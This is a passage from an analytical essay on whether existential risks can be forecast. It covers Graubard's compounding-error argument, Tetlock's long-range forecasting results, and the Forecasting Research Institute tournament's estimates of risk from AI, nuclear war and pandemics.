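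He also used a scheme from *The Simulation Manifesto*, a later paper by Tetlock and the political scientist Ian Lustick. They sorted forecasting problems into four quadrants by the quality of the available data and theory, and recommended computer simulations when there are too few historical examples. Graubard placed his zone in three of the quadrants, ideally the one with both good data and good theory.

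Existential risk lacks both, but he thought the bigger problem was that its system effects compound until forecasters can't predict the outcome. These effects are very hard to untangle, and even if someone managed it, small errors would ruin the answer. After enough compounding, he wrote, the difference between an 85% forecast and a 10% forecast becomes "effectively zero".

His example was the 2016 US presidential election. FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning and HuffPost gave her 98%. She lost, so their Brier scores were about 0.51 and 0.96, which fits his remark that FiveThirtyEight's forecast was roughly 50% better. He attributed the difference to one assumption about whether polls in different states could all be wrong in the same direction. A candidate who needs to win only one of three states, and has an 80% chance in each, would lose all three less than 1%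 of the time if the polling errors were unrelated, but 20% of the time if the errors always went together.

The example supports only part of his argument. It shows how badly one wrong assumption about connections can distort a forecast, but FiveThirtyEight had noticed the connection and was able to allow for it because past elections show how polling errors move together. Nobody has a similar record of past extinctions, so the example is better evidence that data matters than that some system effects can never be worked out.

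Small differences in probability compound when a catastrophe requires several things to happen in a row. If it requires ten, someone who gives each an 80% chance gets 11% overall, and someone who gives each 90% gets 35%. To get from 10% to 85% overall, a forecaster would have to raise every step from about 79% to 98%. That is a big change to make ten times, but Scoblic and Samotsvety were 47 percentage points apart on a single step. If the mistakes are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel out. They won't cancel out if they share a cause, such as a general belief that governments handle crises well.

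Small errors in a yearly estimate also build up over time. A 10% risk over a century is about 0.1% a year, and an 85% risk is about 1.9% a year. Twenty-five years without a catastrophe would be only 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate, so even a long peaceful period would be weak evidence for that rate. The averaging method can matter a great deal too. Samotsvety and Scoblic both cited a 2019 analysis by Luisa Rodríguez, who collected estimates of the yearly risk of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. A simple average of her estimates gives 0.38% a year, while the averaging method that Samotsvety prefers gives 0.13%. Over a century, these become 32% and 12%.

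Sempere accepted that Graubard might be right that forecasters can't tell 10% from 85%, but he didn't think it mattered much. If the numbers are the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, both are high enough to justify many of the same actions. This is a good practical answer for those two numbers, but it works less well when one of the numbers is very small.

### Forecasts over 25 years

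Some evidence on long-range forecasting appeared after Graubard wrote. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score all the answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports on questions about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would see their borders change.

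On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also did better than someone who always gave the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, though both groups did better than the base rate. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, and the errors grew about two and a half times faster for borders.

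These results count against the idea of a zone that ends after a few years. They fit Graubard's version better, since he defined the zone by data, theory and system effects, and building a bomb is a slow process that specialists understand fairly well. But they don't show that anyone can forecast extinction. The researchers chose events that change slowly and have happened before, with base rates between 5% and 25% over long periods. They had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The specialists' advantage also disappeared when the researchers tested the role of luck by rescoring the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022.

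### The existential risk tournament

Tetlock was already recruiting for a tournament on existential risk when Graubard and de Neufville gave their interview. De Neufville was excited about it because it would pair forecasters with specialists on questions about rarer and more distant events than usual. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, published the results. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organizers encouraged the two groups to share knowledge, debate, and try to persuade each other.

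Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the main numbers in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for the catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction, which has no historical precedent.

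Karger acknowledged that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that both groups might be wrong. He still thought these numbers were worth having, because people who argue about policy already rely on unstated guesses about the risk, and writing those guesses down shows where they disagree. Graubard's argument doesn't apply to this use of forecasts, which would be worthwhile even if none of the numbers were accurate.

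The tournament covered artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its organizers followed up with a smaller study on AI, bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought that by the end they understood each other's arguments, but their estimates had barely changed.

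The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. They found that the best single question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. This is a serious problem for forecasting as Graubard practised it. On Ukraine he had a list of signals to watch and could change his forecast every day, but here neither group expects to see much in the next few years that would change its mind. Sempere's answer doesn't help much either, since a government that put the risk at 25% would probably act very differently from one that put it at 0.1%.

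Graubard gave no forecast about AI in his Forum comment or in the 80,000 Hours interview, but one result of the follow-up resembles his reason for leaving the date out of his nuclear forecast. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The set included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the world's population, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, the two groups seem to disagree much more about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it eventually will.
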